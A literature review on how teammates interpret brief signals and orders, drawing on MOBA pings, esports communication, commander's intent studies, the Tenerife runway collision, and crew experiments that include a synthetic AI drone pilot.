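*Understanding Player's Gesture-Based Communicative Behavior in MOBA Games* (2023) studies individual pings in the same game, using a framework that covers the situation before each ping, the ping itself, and what happens immediately afterwards. The situation influences whether players ping and which ping they choose, and the team's performance improves right after the ping.

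Comparing play just before and just after a ping gives better evidence than a match total, because a player's general skill hardly changes between the two moments. But the same event can lead to both the ping and what the team does next. If three opponents have just died, someone will probably ping the dragon, and the team will probably kill it. A fair comparison needs other moments when three opponents had died and nobody pinged, and even those may differ in ways that the game doesn't record. For example, two friends on a private voice call may have already agreed to attack the dragon and see no need to ping it.

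Wuertz, Bateman and Tang (2017), in *Why players use pings and annotations in Dota 2*, analysed eight replays of that game, another MOBA, and surveyed 167 experienced players. They identified six motives for using pings and annotations (lines drawn freely over the game). The players considered pings essential for winning, but not annotations. An annotation can show a route or surround an area, so it can carry far more information than a ping, but it takes longer to make, which may be why players think they can win without it. The survey measured players' beliefs, though, and they may overrate a tool they use all the time.

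Seven of the 22 players interviewed by Lee and colleagues explained some of their signals as "a force of habit". For instance, they had seen others ping an ability that was ready to use and had started doing it too. A pragmatic listener assumes that senders choose their signals for a reason, so it may read an intent into these pings that the sender didn't have.

### How a warning turns into an insult

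Game designers decide each ping's intended meaning, and in Guo's view, MOBA players largely keep to it. However, in a master's thesis on League of Legends matches streamed on Twitch, Lopez reports that players extend a single ping to new topics and combine several pings into longer messages to make themselves clearer.

The meaning of the "Enemy Missing" ping depends on context. Early in a match, each player watches a different opponent, and if that opponent disappears, the ping warns teammates that an attack may be coming. But its symbol is a question mark, so when a player puts it on a teammate who has just made a mistake, it looks more like "what are you doing?" A newcomer who relies on the label will look for a missing opponent instead.

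The receiver can tell these uses apart with the same arithmetic that applies to the dragon ping. Suppose that nine in ten "Enemy Missing" pings are warnings and one is a complaint. Suppose also that players put 2% of their warnings directly on a teammate, but 60% of their complaints. For a ping on a teammate, the weights are

- warning: 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018
- complaint: 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06

The probability of a complaint is therefore 0.06 / 0.078, or about 77%, even though complaints are rare overall. If the sender then repeats the ping several times, and people complaining do this ten times as often as people giving a warning, the probability rises to about 97%. These numbers are made up to illustrate how position and repetition can reverse a ping's meaning while its label stays the same.

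The kind of complaint is harder to identify. The sender may want the teammate to play more carefully, may be assigning blame for a lost fight, or may just be mocking. Even an observer sitting beside the player can't always tell. Lee and colleagues include among their sample interview questions one about what a player meant by repeatedly sending "Enemy Missing" pings to an ally.

Insulting pings can also cause players to miss later warnings. One participant received a barrage of them from the teammate who shared the same part of the map, and muted that teammate's pings. The participant agreed that pings were vital, but muting the insults also blocked any real warnings from the player best placed to give them.

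### Why strangers trust silence

Typed messages can cause trouble even when friendly. Most of Lee and colleagues' participants saw some value in steady, well-informed communication, but thought talking to strangers rarely ended well. They saw a very talkative teammate as someone who might turn abusive if the match went badly, whatever the messages said. One participant admired a teammate for staying positive when there was plenty to criticise, but later in the match that teammate began criticising the others.

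The players treated chat as evidence about the sender's character, separately from its content, so a useful suggestion could make its sender look worse. When they judged a talkative teammate, they worried more that the team would later break down than about being distracted, though distraction did bother some of them. Lee and colleagues had expected, based on earlier research on teams, that players would dislike constant messages because they were distracting.

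Fear of blame also keeps players from leading. One participant said that if he made a call and it failed, the others would hold it against him later. Five participants didn't suggest plans when they were playing badly, because they felt that only players who were doing well had the right to lead. So a receiver can't safely conclude that a quiet teammate agrees with the plan or has nothing better to suggest, since the teammate may be quiet only because they are playing badly.

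Some participants preferred to respond by moving rather than in words. The sender then has to infer their goal from their path, as in the maze experiments of Baker and colleagues. One participant complained that teammates sometimes started towards him and then turned around. Other teammates answered his ping with one of their own but didn't come.

*Playing with Strangers* (Kou and Gui, 2014), an older study of the same game, describes communication between teammates more favorably. It draws on interviews with 30 experienced players, one of whom said that "every aspect of the game needs communication". Players in that study tried to set a friendly tone with greetings before the match, whereas Lee and colleagues found a marked lack of conversation at that stage. But many players in the older study found it hard to give advice. One said that teammates usually took it as an insult, even if it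 was just a request to play more safely.

Several things could explain the difference. Players may have become warier over the decade between the two sets of interviews, and one participant in the later set recalled that friendly chat before matches used to be more common. The first set of players also came from North America and the second from South Korea. Each sample is also skewed. Kou and Gui read 200 chat logs from a system that Riot Games used to identify and punish bad behaviour, and these logs are likely to contain more quarrels than ordinary matches. In Lee and colleagues' main sample, the participant's team lost 14 of the 22 matches.

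Strangers may also influence one another less than the effort they put into chat suggests. Lopez found that whether a team surrenders depends on the state of the match, not on how persuasively anyone argues for surrendering.

### What practised teams say aloud

*Verbal Communication, Coordinated Effort, and Performance in Esports Teams* (Eldadi, Fitoussi and Tenenbaum, 2025) compared expert and non-expert teams over eight matches of the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. The players made 4,040 statements totaling 22,490 words, an average of about 5.6 words per statement. Experts spoke more than twice as many words as non-experts (15,727 versus 6,763).

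The experts talked more often and at a faster pace, mostly to state facts or discuss actions. They often followed one factual statement with another, or one remark about an action with another. When someone expressed uncertainty, a teammate often acknowledged it. Non-experts switched more between remarks unrelated to the game and expressions of emotion.

The experts also shared the talking more evenly, which suggests that they weren't four silent players taking orders from one shot-caller. One player may still have made the decisions while the other four reported what they saw, and word counts can't show whether that happened. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research that linked more hierarchy in League of Legends teams to higher collective intelligence, so equal shares of talk may not be best in every game.

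Esports players say practice lets them talk less. Members of experienced teams know each other's skills and personalities, so they can predict how a teammate will respond and make quick decisions with fewer words. With strangers, they rely on their experience of the game and their knowledge of how the roles depend on each other. This may be compatible with the Counter-Strike result, which seems to point the other way, because players can learn to predict a teammate's next move but not that an opponent has just appeared behind a wall. Expert teams may leave out what everyone expects and mostly report new information. Experiments with crews test this kind of implicit coordination more directly.

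Teams can do some of their communicating before play begins. *Communication Patterns Predict Team Skill in Multiplayer Online Games* uses direct messages between members of clans, which are permanent teams, in the game World of Tanks. Higher-rated clans send more messages before battles. Planning in advance would build common ground, so that a short call is enough during the battle. But ambitious clans probably also practise more and recruit better players, which could explain their ratings instead.

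A similar pattern appears in Pommerman, a game in which teammates lay bombs to trap their opponents. *Pow-Wow* (2020) sorts the messages between partners into 25 overlapping categories. Messages that set out a shared plan at the start, such as an agreement to corner one opponent together, were most common in wins, less common in ties, and least common in losses. In successful games, players often told their partner what to do or announced their own next move.

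Most comparisons between experts and novices mix skill at the game with time spent playing together, because experts usually have more of both. Reitman (2022), in *Generalizable Communication Styles in Novice and Expert Team Performance*, separates the two by comparing four kinds of League of Legends team, with more or less expertise in the game and more or less experience as a team. If expertise alone is enough for short calls to work, a skilled partner joining a team of strangers can use them at once, but if the calls depend on shared history, that partner will misread some of them however well it plays.

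### Voice and pings in the laboratory

In *Investigating the Impact of Cooperative Communication Mechanics on Player Performance*, Vaddi, Toups and colleagues (2016) tested whether voice and in-game signals helped 20 pairs of players in Portal 2. In this game, two people solve physical puzzles by shooting portals onto walls and floors, then passing through them. Each pair played four puzzles in random order, one each with voice, in-game signals, both, and neither. The partners sat in separate rooms and had up to 30 minutes per puzzle.

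The signals included gestures and two kinds of ping. A "look" ping only marks a spot, like the plain ping in League of Legends. A "timer" ping also shows a three-second countdown that ends in "GO", so that both players can press a button at the same moment. Neither ping specifies what to do, but a pair of buttons often makes the action obvious.

Pairs reached the first milestone in a puzzle faster with voice, or with voice and signals together, than with neither. No other differences were statistically significant, so signals alone were not clearly better than nothing, and adding them to voice was not clearly better than voice alone. Vaddi and colleagues recommend that designers offer both voice and signals, but the timings mainly support offering voice.

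At the second milestone, the form of communication made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the partners had learned to coordinate by then, but the test may also have been too weak to detect a difference. Some pairs never reached the milestone in some conditions, and only ten pairs remained in the analysis. Those ten were presumably among the better pairs and may have needed less help.

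Players in the condition without communication had no microphone or pings, but they still communicated by firing portals at things they wanted their partner to notice. They fired an average of 167 shots, close to the 179 shots and pings combined in the condition with signals only. Most shots also helped to solve the puzzle, and Vaddi and colleagues could not separate those from the ones meant as messages. The study therefore partly compares built-in pings with improvised ones.

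The partners in each pair had known each other for between one month and 19 years. Pairs who had known each other longer tended to reach the first milestone sooner, although the correlation just missed statistical significance (*r* = −0.43, *p* = 0.058). Some players said it helped to know what their partner would understand from a gesture. Others thought knowing the partner was no use unless the partner also knew the game. Among short-lived teams of strangers in Portal 2, those that typed more messages tended to perform worse, even after controlling for earlier experience, though this may be because struggling teams had more to discuss.

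Competitive matches are harder to study in this way because the opponents add so much luck. *Collection and Validation of Psychophysiological Data from Professional and Amateur Players* (2020) describes matches in which one amateur and one professional team played with and without communication. Both teams beat computer-controlled opponents every time. Against people, their combined record was one win in six matches with communication and three wins in six without it. If communication made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would appear more than half the time.

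### What match records leave out

A game log records the signal and what happened next, but not what the sender wanted, so it can't show whether a team that attacked the dragon had understood the ping. The result of the attack doesn't show this either, because a team can win after misreading a ping or be ambushed after understanding it.

In League of Legends, most pings also produce a line of text in the chat, but a plain ping on the ground does not. Researchers who worked only from chat logs would miss these plain pings, which leave the most for teammates to infer.

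Interviews can recover some of the intent. When the action was too intense for questions, Lee and colleagues waited only until it calmed down or the match ended, so the players had little time to forget. But they interviewed only one member of each team, so they could learn what that player meant by a ping or how they interpreted someone else's, but couldn't compare the sender's and a receiver's accounts of the same ping. To count misunderstandings, researchers would have to show a replay to the sender and the receivers separately and ask each what the ping meant.

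An AI teammate that learns only from logs and results has the same limitation. It can learn which responses to a ping tend to come before a win, but these may not be the responses the sender wanted. If teams usually do better when they ignore a weak player's calls, the AI will learn to ignore that player.

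## Studies of orders misread between people

*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* (Shattuck, 2000) compared what commanders wanted in a crisis with what the subordinates who received their orders decided to do. Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and professor at West Point, questioned the two groups separately.

His subject was commander's intent, the part of an order that explains what an operation is for. Marine Corps University's *2-29 The Cmdr's Intent* describes it as a clear and concise expression of purpose that guides subordinates when they have no specific orders. A statement of intent is much longer than a ping, but its receiver similarly has to work out what the sender would want in a situation the message doesn't mention.

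### Four battalions and 32 surprises

Shattuck studied two armoured battalions, one mechanised infantry battalion and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. They thought the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

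Two surprise reports followed. In one, the companies could not carry out their assigned task but could still achieve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statement gave enough information to guide them in both cases. Each battalion commander explained how he expected the company commanders to respond, the company commanders gave their own answers, and the battalion commander judged whether those answers matched what he expected.

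The 16 company commanders had two reports each, which made 32 episodes. The superiors found a match in 17 (53%). Shattuck set aside three of these as coincidences, because the company commander had misread the available information but happened to arrive at the expected action. In another three, the company commander's decision was substantially different, but the superior accepted it because the commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without these six, 11 matches remained (34%).

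The company commanders who matched began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and said that they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The others generally did not mention the statement, and their mistakes had several causes:

- Some had poor tactical knowledge. One wanted to move his unit when there was no time, so the enemy would have hit it from the side on the way.
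- A few could not tolerate uncertainty and would not act without more information.
- Some overlooked facts in the report, such as the condition of enemy units.
- Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event nearby threatened the battalion's larger goal.
- In some cases the two commanders disagreed about the meaning of a technical term, such as "delay".

Only the last of these is a misunderstanding of words. An officer who misjudges how long a move takes may know exactly what his superior wants and still choose an action that prevents it. An AI teammate could fail in the same way, so a wrong response to a ping doesn't prove that the AI misread it.

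The company commanders had served under their superiors for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no sign that longer service led to better matches. Marine Corps University teaches that the right length for an intent statement depends partly on how long the commander and subordinates have worked together. Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest benefit from shared experience, but the result is a reason not to shorten orders just because people have served together for a long time.

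The 34% is also imprecise. Even if the 32 episodes were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 52%. They were not independent, because each company commander supplied two episodes and each superior judged eight. The study also had no comparison group that worked without an intent statement, so it can't show how much the statements helped.

### One right answer or several

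In *Mission Command*, the Canadian defence scientist Stewart (2009) objects to how Shattuck scored the answers. The battalion commanders seem to have judged whether a response matched the action they had in mind, but an intent statement may instead set bounds within which subordinates are free to find their own solution. Stewart calls the first approach "problem solving" and the second "problem bounding", terms he takes from the command researchers David Alberts and Richard Hayes.

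In the bounding view, two different actions can both be correct. A commander who wants to protect a supply route might expect a company to block a road, but the company could also do so by holding a hill above the route. Shattuck's scoring would count holding the hill as a failure. Stewart suggests that the three decisions accepted for being on "the right lines" may have been of this kind. Nobody checked whether any of the 15 rejected responses also fell within the superior's intent.

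The same data therefore give very different success rates, depending on the standard:

| What counts as success | Episodes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The expected action, chosen for sound reasons | 11 | 34% |
| The above, plus the three decisions "along the right lines" | 14 | 44% |
| The above, plus the three coincidences | 17 | 53% |
| Any action within the bounds of the intent | unknown | at least 34% |

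Stewart reads the 34% as a measure of how often subordinates shared their superior's plan, and therefore as only a lower limit on how often they served his intent. The true figure must be below 100%, because some of the rejected responses would have failed by any standard, including the move that exposed a company to attack. The superiors also allowed some leeway, accepting three decisions that differed substantially from their own, so it is unlikely that all 15 rejected responses were good alternatives, though some may have been.

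Neither standard is right for every order. Stewart notes that close agreement with the superior makes it easier to coordinate several units but can suppress subordinates' creativity. If a neighbouring company is counting on someone to block the road, holding the hill may leave a gap even though it protects the supplies. Similarly, a teammate who responds to a dragon ping by blocking the opponents' path may serve the sender's goal as well as one who attacks, unless the attack needs all five players.

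### What commanders put in writing

Some orders are misread because the sender leaves out information. In the early 1990s, the decision researcher Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements from US Army field exercises. According to Stewart, 34 of them described the desired outcome, but only eight gave the mission's higher-level purpose, although army practice was for commanders to understand the plan two levels above their own. More than a third of the content described the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the order.

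A subordinate needs to know the purpose most when the plan has failed, but 27 of the 35 statements left it out. Klein suggested that the commanders may have had little higher purpose to write about, because the exercises involved brigades and battalions but no activity by the larger units above them.

Limits on an action also ranked low. Of Klein's categories, "anti-goals", or outcomes to avoid, appeared least often. When P. J. Murphy asked 76 members of the Australian forces to rate eight possible components of an intent statement, anti-goals again came last. Constraints ranked somewhat higher in both studies. These results fit the idea that senders tend to leave limits unsaid, but they don't show whether subordinates could have guessed them.

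Stewart thinks national habits may explain some of the omissions. In a survey of 30 British and 30 American officers, more than 80% of the British chose the higher commander's intent as the most important part of an order, and none chose the assigned task. Among the Americans, about 40% chose intent and roughly 30% chose the task. A subordinate with little freedom has less need to know an order's purpose, so an army that issues detailed plans may see less reason to explain it. This is speculation, as Stewart says, and what officers say they value in a survey may differ from what they write in the field.

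Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007), in *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, used a finer measure than a simple match. In a simulated law enforcement task, they had people rank possible courses of action, then calculated the rank correlation between the leader's order and the subordinate's. A common version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of actions and *d* is the difference between the two ranks of each action. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

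For instance, a commander might rank four actions as hold, withdraw, reinforce and attack. A subordinate who swaps only the first two has a rank correlation of 1 − (6 × 2)/60 = 0.8 with the commander, although a test of first choices would record a mismatch. Another subordinate who also puts "hold" first but reverses the other three would pass that test, with a correlation of only 1 − (6 × 8)/60 = 0.2. If holding became impossible, this subordinate would probably attack, which is the commander's last choice.

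Winner and colleagues found that when missions changed unexpectedly, leaders and subordinates agreed more if the intent statement gave the values for setting priorities than if it named preferred actions. This supports Klein's concern about intent statements that give so much space to the plan. The measure only partly addresses Stewart's objection, because it gives credit for near agreement, but a ranking doesn't show which actions a commander would tolerate and which he would forbid.

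### Why senders do not notice

In experiments, people regularly overestimate how well others understand them, so a sender may not think to add a few words or check that they were understood. Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly, psychologists at the University of Chicago, tested this in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). They gave 40 pairs of people sentences with two possible meanings, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have the gun. The speaker tried to convey one meaning by tone of voice, then estimated whether the listener had understood.

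The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reports that speakers thought they had conveyed their meaning 72% of the time. Listeners understood them 61% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%. Another 37 people, who knew the intended meanings and heard recordings, estimated the speakers' success at 56%. They did not systematically overestimate it, so knowing the intended meaning can't fully explain the speakers' overconfidence. Keysar suggests that speaking takes mental effort, and that speakers give too much weight to the pauses and stresses they deliberately add.

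Both the newspaper and Schonwlad, in the university news report *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information*, say that speakers who thought they had been understood were wrong 46% of the time. That doesn't fit the other figures. The 46% is probably the share of misunderstandings that speakers failed to notice. If so, those cases make up 0.46 × 39%, or 18%, of all sentences. Speakers also doubted 12% of their successes, so they recognised the other 88%, or 54% of all sentences. Together these account for the 72% of sentences that speakers thought had worked. On this reading, about a quarter of those sentences (18 out of 72) had failed.

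A larger experiment, in *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022), tested 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers with phrases that had four possible meanings. Listeners chose the right one 44% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Speakers thought the figure was 70%, and listeners thought it was 85%. In 61% of cases, both believed the listener had understood, and they were wrong in nearly half of those. So about 29% of all phrases ended in a misunderstanding that neither person noticed.

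Such overconfidence would distort a receiver's calculation of when to act. Under Horvitz's rule, a listener who is 85% sure should act even if an unwanted action would do five times as much harm as a wanted one would do good. With a 44% chance of being right, even an action with equal harm and benefit is not worth taking. The listeners' confidence also poorly predicted which phrases they had misunderstood, with an average correlation of only 0.17 between confidence and accuracy.

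Written messages have the same problem. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* summarises work on e-mail by Kruger and colleagues (2005), who found that writers of sarcastic messages "hear" the sarcasm as they type and expect it to be obvious. Recipients also overestimated their own understanding, although they did not know the intended meaning. A player who sends a plain ping as an urgent warning may likewise "hear" urgency that the team does not, because the ping always sounds the same.

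Familiarity can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *The closeness-communication bias*, Savitsky, Keysar and colleagues (2010) tested 24 married couples, together for an average of 14.4 years. Speakers expected their spouses to understand ambiguous phrases better than strangers would, but the spouses did not do significantly better. In a similar test with student couples, partners did only marginally better than strangers.

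In another of their experiments, people followed a partner's spoken instructions to move objects on a grid. They knew that the partner could not see some of the objects and so would never mean those. Yet they took hold of a hidden object that fitted the words in 24% of trials when the partner was a friend, and in 15% when the partner was a stranger. Savitsky and colleagues argue that people watch for differences between their own point of view and a stranger's, but are less careful to do so with a friend. This could help explain why Shattuck found no benefit from longer service, although his officers were doing a different task and were not necessarily friends.

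*Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026) found that Italian listeners overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of a distant Chinese dialect. A half-familiar code may therefore be riskier than an unfamiliar one, because the receiver is less likely to suspect a mistake.

These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for ordinary conversation, because the listeners could not ask questions and the researchers had chosen ambiguous phrases. But the participants knew the phrases were ambiguous, and people in daily life often don't. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* also cites a study of hospital shift changes, in which doctors could talk freely. For 60% of patients, the incoming doctor did not identify the information the departing doctor considered most important, yet both thought the handover had gone well.

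### "We are now at take-off"

On March 27, 1977, two Boeing 747s collided on a runway at Tenerife in the Canary Islands, killing 583 people. A bomb at a nearby airport had diverted both planes to Tenerife, where parked aircraft blocked the usual taxiway, so both had to taxi on the runway. The KLM plane went to the far end and turned around while the Pan Am plane followed, looking for its exit. Low cloud hid both from the control tower.

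*Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, includes a timed transcript. The KLM copilot told the tower that the plane was ready for take-off and waiting for its "ATC clearance", which gives a route to follow after departure. Permission to take off is a separate instruction. The controller gave the route, including the words "right turn after takeoff". The copilot read it back and added, "we are now at take-off". The captain began to take off while the copilot was still speaking.

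People understood the copilot's last phrase in different ways:

| Who heard it | How they took it |
|---|---|
| The controller | The plane was in position and waiting |
| The Pan Am crew | Not clearly a take-off, but they announced that they were still on the runway |
| Spanish, American and Dutch investigators, on first hearing the tape | Almost none of them realised that the plane was taking off |

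The controller replied "Okay" and, about two seconds later, told KLM to stand by for take-off. At the same moment, the Pan Am crew reported that they were still taxiing, and the overlapping transmissions produced a whistle in the KLM cockpit. The Spanish investigators thought the tower's message was still intelligible. KLM's flight engineer then heard Pan Am promise to report when it was clear of the runway, and asked the captain whether the plane was still on it. The captain answered emphatically that Pan Am was clear. The planes collided about 13 seconds after the engineer's question.

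*Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (Spain's Secretary of Civil Aviation, 1978) gives the captain's conduct as the fundamental cause. He took off without permission, did not obey the order to stand by, did not stop when Pan Am reported that it was on the runway, and dismissed the engineer's question. The report lists "inadequate language" only as a contributing factor. Another statement of the cause, quoted by the Aviation Safety Network, puts more weight on language and attributes the misunderstanding to "usual terminology" that both sides used and misinterpreted.

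The copilot's phrase can't have caused the captain to start the take-off, because the plane was already moving when the copilot finished saying it. But it may have kept the controller from intervening. The controller said "Okay" 29 seconds before the collision, and a clear "we are taking off" might have led him to order the plane to stop instead. The captain may have over-interpreted the earlier message, taking a route clearance that mentioned take-off as permission to go.

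Other pressures made a mistake more likely. Captains risked prosecution if they exceeded the limit in new Dutch rules on working hours, and the weather could have closed the airport to departures at any moment. The investigators also thought the captain's great prestige may have kept the copilot and engineer from objecting further.

The Pan Am crew also received an ambiguous order, to leave by the third exit, and asked the controller to confirm it. He answered, "The third one, sir, one, two, three, third, third one." A clarifying question helps only if the answer distinguishes between the possible meanings, and his answer confirmed the number but not where to start counting. The crew continued past exit C-3 towards C-4. The Spanish report says they should have asked whether he meant C-3 or C-4, but describes this as a minor factor because they never reported that they had left the runway.

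A single accident can show that trained professionals using a formal code can misread one another, and recordings can show how it happened, second by second. One accident can't show how often this happens, because nobody investigates the flights on which a crew uses the same loose phrase and departs safely. It also can't show how much each cause contributed, because the causes all occurred together. The same words might have done no harm if visibility had been better or the captain less hurried.

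The Spanish investigators recommended complying exactly with instructions and using standard, concise and unequivocal language. They also wanted controllers to leave the word "take-off" out of route clearances and to allow enough time between the route clearance and permission to take off. A captain waiting for permission would then be less likely to mistake a route clearance for it.

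## Experiments with crews that must anticipate one another, some with an AI member

Standard wording makes a message clearer, but a crew under pressure may not have time to exchange many messages. Crews can save time through implicit coordination, in which members anticipate their teammates and adjust to them. For example, a League of Legends player who sees a teammate walking towards the dragon may guard the path without any message being sent. Researchers also use the term for sending information before a teammate asks for it, because the sender has to anticipate the need. They call this pushing information, and they call getting it by asking pulling information.

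Asking a teammate for information (pulling) is slower than sending it unasked (pushing), because pulling takes both a question and an answer. In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) found that crews using text chat took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a message. A question and its answer would sit unread for about 21 seconds in total. A pushed message waits only once, and the teammate may open it before needing the information. But the sender has to guess what the teammate lacks, and a wrong guess gives a busy person one more message to read.

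### Teaching navy crews to ask less

In 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian passenger plane. An officer had told the captain that the plane was descending, without checking his own display, which would have shown it climbing. Such disasters led the Navy to fund research on decisions under stress. As part of this research, Entin, Serfaty and colleagues at the company Alphatech tested whether crews could learn, when their workload rose, to shift from explicit coordination, which relies on requests and answers, to implicit coordination.

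*Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams* (Sperry, 1995) describes an experiment with 59 military officers and one civilian, who formed 12 crews of five. Each crew worked in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a warship tracks nearby ships and aircraft, known as contacts. Four members identified the contacts and reported to the fifth, a tactical action officer, who decided what to do. Each crew played two scenarios before training and two after. One scenario in each pair had more contacts and was meant to be more stressful.

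Four crews got no extra training. Another four learned to recognise signs of stress in the team and to change how they coordinated. The last four got similar training, and their leader also summarised the situation from time to time. Green (1994) explains in *The Effectiveness of Tactical Adaptation and Coordination Training on Team Performance* that the other members then only had to report relevant information that differed from the summary. The leader could therefore learn something from their silence, as a player can from the absence of a danger ping. Silence could also mislead the leader, since a member who had missed the summary would stay silent too.

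The usual measure of implicit coordination is the anticipation ratio:

anticipation ratio = messages that transfer information / messages that request it

Sperry defines a transfer as a message that nobody requested, such as an unprompted report that track 2341 is an Iranian fighter. "What is the speed of track 1234?" is a request, and "roger" is neither. A crew that makes 60 requests and 90 transfers in a scenario has a ratio of transfers to requests of 1.5. If it later needs only 30 requests for the same 90 transfers, the ratio doubles to 3. But a crew that makes 10 requests and 30 transfers also scores 3, although its members share a third as much information. The ratio also depends on how researchers count answers. If answers counted as transfers, a crew that only asked and answered questions would score 1 instead of 0.

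Green concluded that the training significantly changed how well the crews performed, but found no conclusive effect of stress on performance. The training result is fairly fragile because each group had only four crews. The training also covered several skills at once, so pushing information may not account for the whole effect. Entin and Serfaty's later article, *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), links implicit coordination to fewer errors under heavy workloads.

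Sperry compared the four best crews with the three worst after training. The best crews had better teamwork and more confidence in their leader, but they also reported a heavier workload. Anticipating other people may take effort, even when it reduces the number of messages. High stress made crews less oriented towards teamwork and worsened their communication, so crews may stop anticipating one another when they most need to.

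### Which unrequested messages help

Some unrequested messages are not useful. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 13 teams of four played Blocks World for Teams, a computer game in which players search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone. Players could see only the blocks in the room they were in and communicated by choosing messages from menus.

The researchers divided unrequested messages into two kinds. Deliberative messages were about the blocks the team still had to deliver, such as "Room A2 contains a yellow block". Reactive messages gave other news, such as "I am in Room A1". In the hardest task, teams had to deliver blocks of five colours in a fixed order, and the five fastest teams sent deliberative messages at a higher rate than the five slowest. In the easiest task, teams had to deliver six blue blocks in any order, and the slowest teams sent more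 reactive messages.

The result for deliberative messages had a *p*-value of 0.039, which missed the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers had set to allow for several comparisons. Teams that finish sooner can also have a higher message rate without sending more messages, which further weakens the result. If two teams each need 20 messages to find the blocks, one that takes two minutes sends 10 per minute, while one that takes four sends 5.

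The anticipation ratio avoids this second problem because it doesn't depend on time. The fastest teams had higher ratios in the medium and hard tasks, and those differences did pass the stricter threshold. So there is reasonable evidence that fast teams volunteer more information relative to what they request, but less evidence about what information they should volunteer.

### A synthetic pilot joins the crew

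Researchers at Arizona State University and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute studied what happens when a machine has to take part in this exchange. Their simulated drone has a crew of three that communicates by text chat. The navigator plans the route, the pilot flies the drone, and the photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground.

For each target, the navigator first gives the pilot the location details and any limits on height and speed. The pilot and photographer then agree on a height and speed that suit the camera. Finally, the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good, so that they can move on. A late message at any stage can delay all three.

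The US Air Force Research Laboratory used ACT-R, a framework for simulating human thought, to build a synthetic pilot with about 2,400 rules and a 58,000-word vocabulary. It still had trouble with the many ways people phrase things, so Cooke and colleagues gave its human partners a message template, which they had to learn before working with the pilot.

The main experiment had 30 crews, and each flew five 40-minute missions. Ten crews had the synthetic pilot and ten had a novice human pilot. In the other ten, a researcher played an expert pilot, following a script for asking for information and passing it on at the right time. The researchers scored each mission mainly on how quickly the crew took good photographs, with deductions for missed targets and time spent in alarm or warning states. They also scored the pilot's flying and how efficiently the crew dealt with each target, rated the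 crew's teamwork, and counted several kinds of message.

| Average result | Synthetic pilot | Novice human pilot | Expert human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score, out of 1,000 | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score, out of 1,000 | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target, out of 1,000 | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Teamwork rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
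| Questions about others' status, first and last mission | 5.5, then 5.8 | 14.2, then 7.4 | 17.9, then 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

McNeese, Demir and colleagues concluded in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018) that crews with the synthetic pilot did as well on whole missions as crews with a novice human pilot, but dealt with targets less efficiently. The synthetic crews scored 44 points higher on missions, but the difference was not statistically significant. With ten crews in each group, the two kinds of crew may have been equally good, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference.

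The comparison may also overstate the synthetic pilot's performance. In four of its 50 missions, the pilot stopped interacting with its partners because of technical faults. Cooke and colleagues treated those scores as missing and replaced them with statistical estimates. This makes sense for studying how a working synthetic pilot affects a crew, but someone choosing an AI teammate for actual use would want to count those missions as failures.

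### How one quiet member can change the others

*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) reviews this experiment and two related ones. It attributes much of the difference between crews to entrainment, in which one member's behaviour gradually changes how the others communicate. The synthetic pilot could answer questions but rarely offered information. If a pilot never announces the drone's height, the photographer has to ask for it or take the picture without knowing it. The pilot's partners also get little in return for their own updates, so they may stop sending them, and eventually the whole crew may share information only when asked.

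To look for such habits, the researchers recorded when each member sent a message and searched for patterns that recurred. Their main measure, determinism, is the share of these recurrences that belong to longer repeated sequences:

determinism = Σ *l* × *P*(*l*) for runs of at least the minimum length / Σ *l* × *P*(*l*) for all runs

Here *l* is the length of a run and *P*(*l*) is the number of runs of that length. If a crew's recurrences consist of two isolated moments, a run of three and a run of five, and only runs of at least two count, determinism is (3 + 5) / 10 = 80%. A crew that repeated one sequence perfectly would score 100%.

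Crews with the synthetic pilot were rigid by such measures, and those with a novice human were less stable. The expert's crews fell between the two and performed best. When something unexpected happened, such as a new target appearing mid-mission, their odds of success were about four times those of the novices' crews. A rigid routine may work for ordinary targets but leave the crew slow to notice that a new one requires a different order of messages.

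The message counts only partly support this explanation. The synthetic crews asked the fewest questions about one another's status, although Cooke and colleagues describe them as pulling information more than pushing it. If the first and last missions are typical, the synthetic crews sent about 2.6 updates per question, compared with about 1.8 for the novices' crews and 1.7 for the expert's. By this rough version of the anticipation ratio, the synthetic crews anticipated one another best, even though they shared the least information.

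The human-only crews improved with experience, asking fewer questions, while the synthetic crews asked about as few at the end as at the start. The synthetic crews' low number of updates doesn't prove that the human partners became quieter, because the totals include the pilot's own messages. If the synthetic pilot sends five fewer updates than a person would, the crew's total drops by five even when its partners behave as before.

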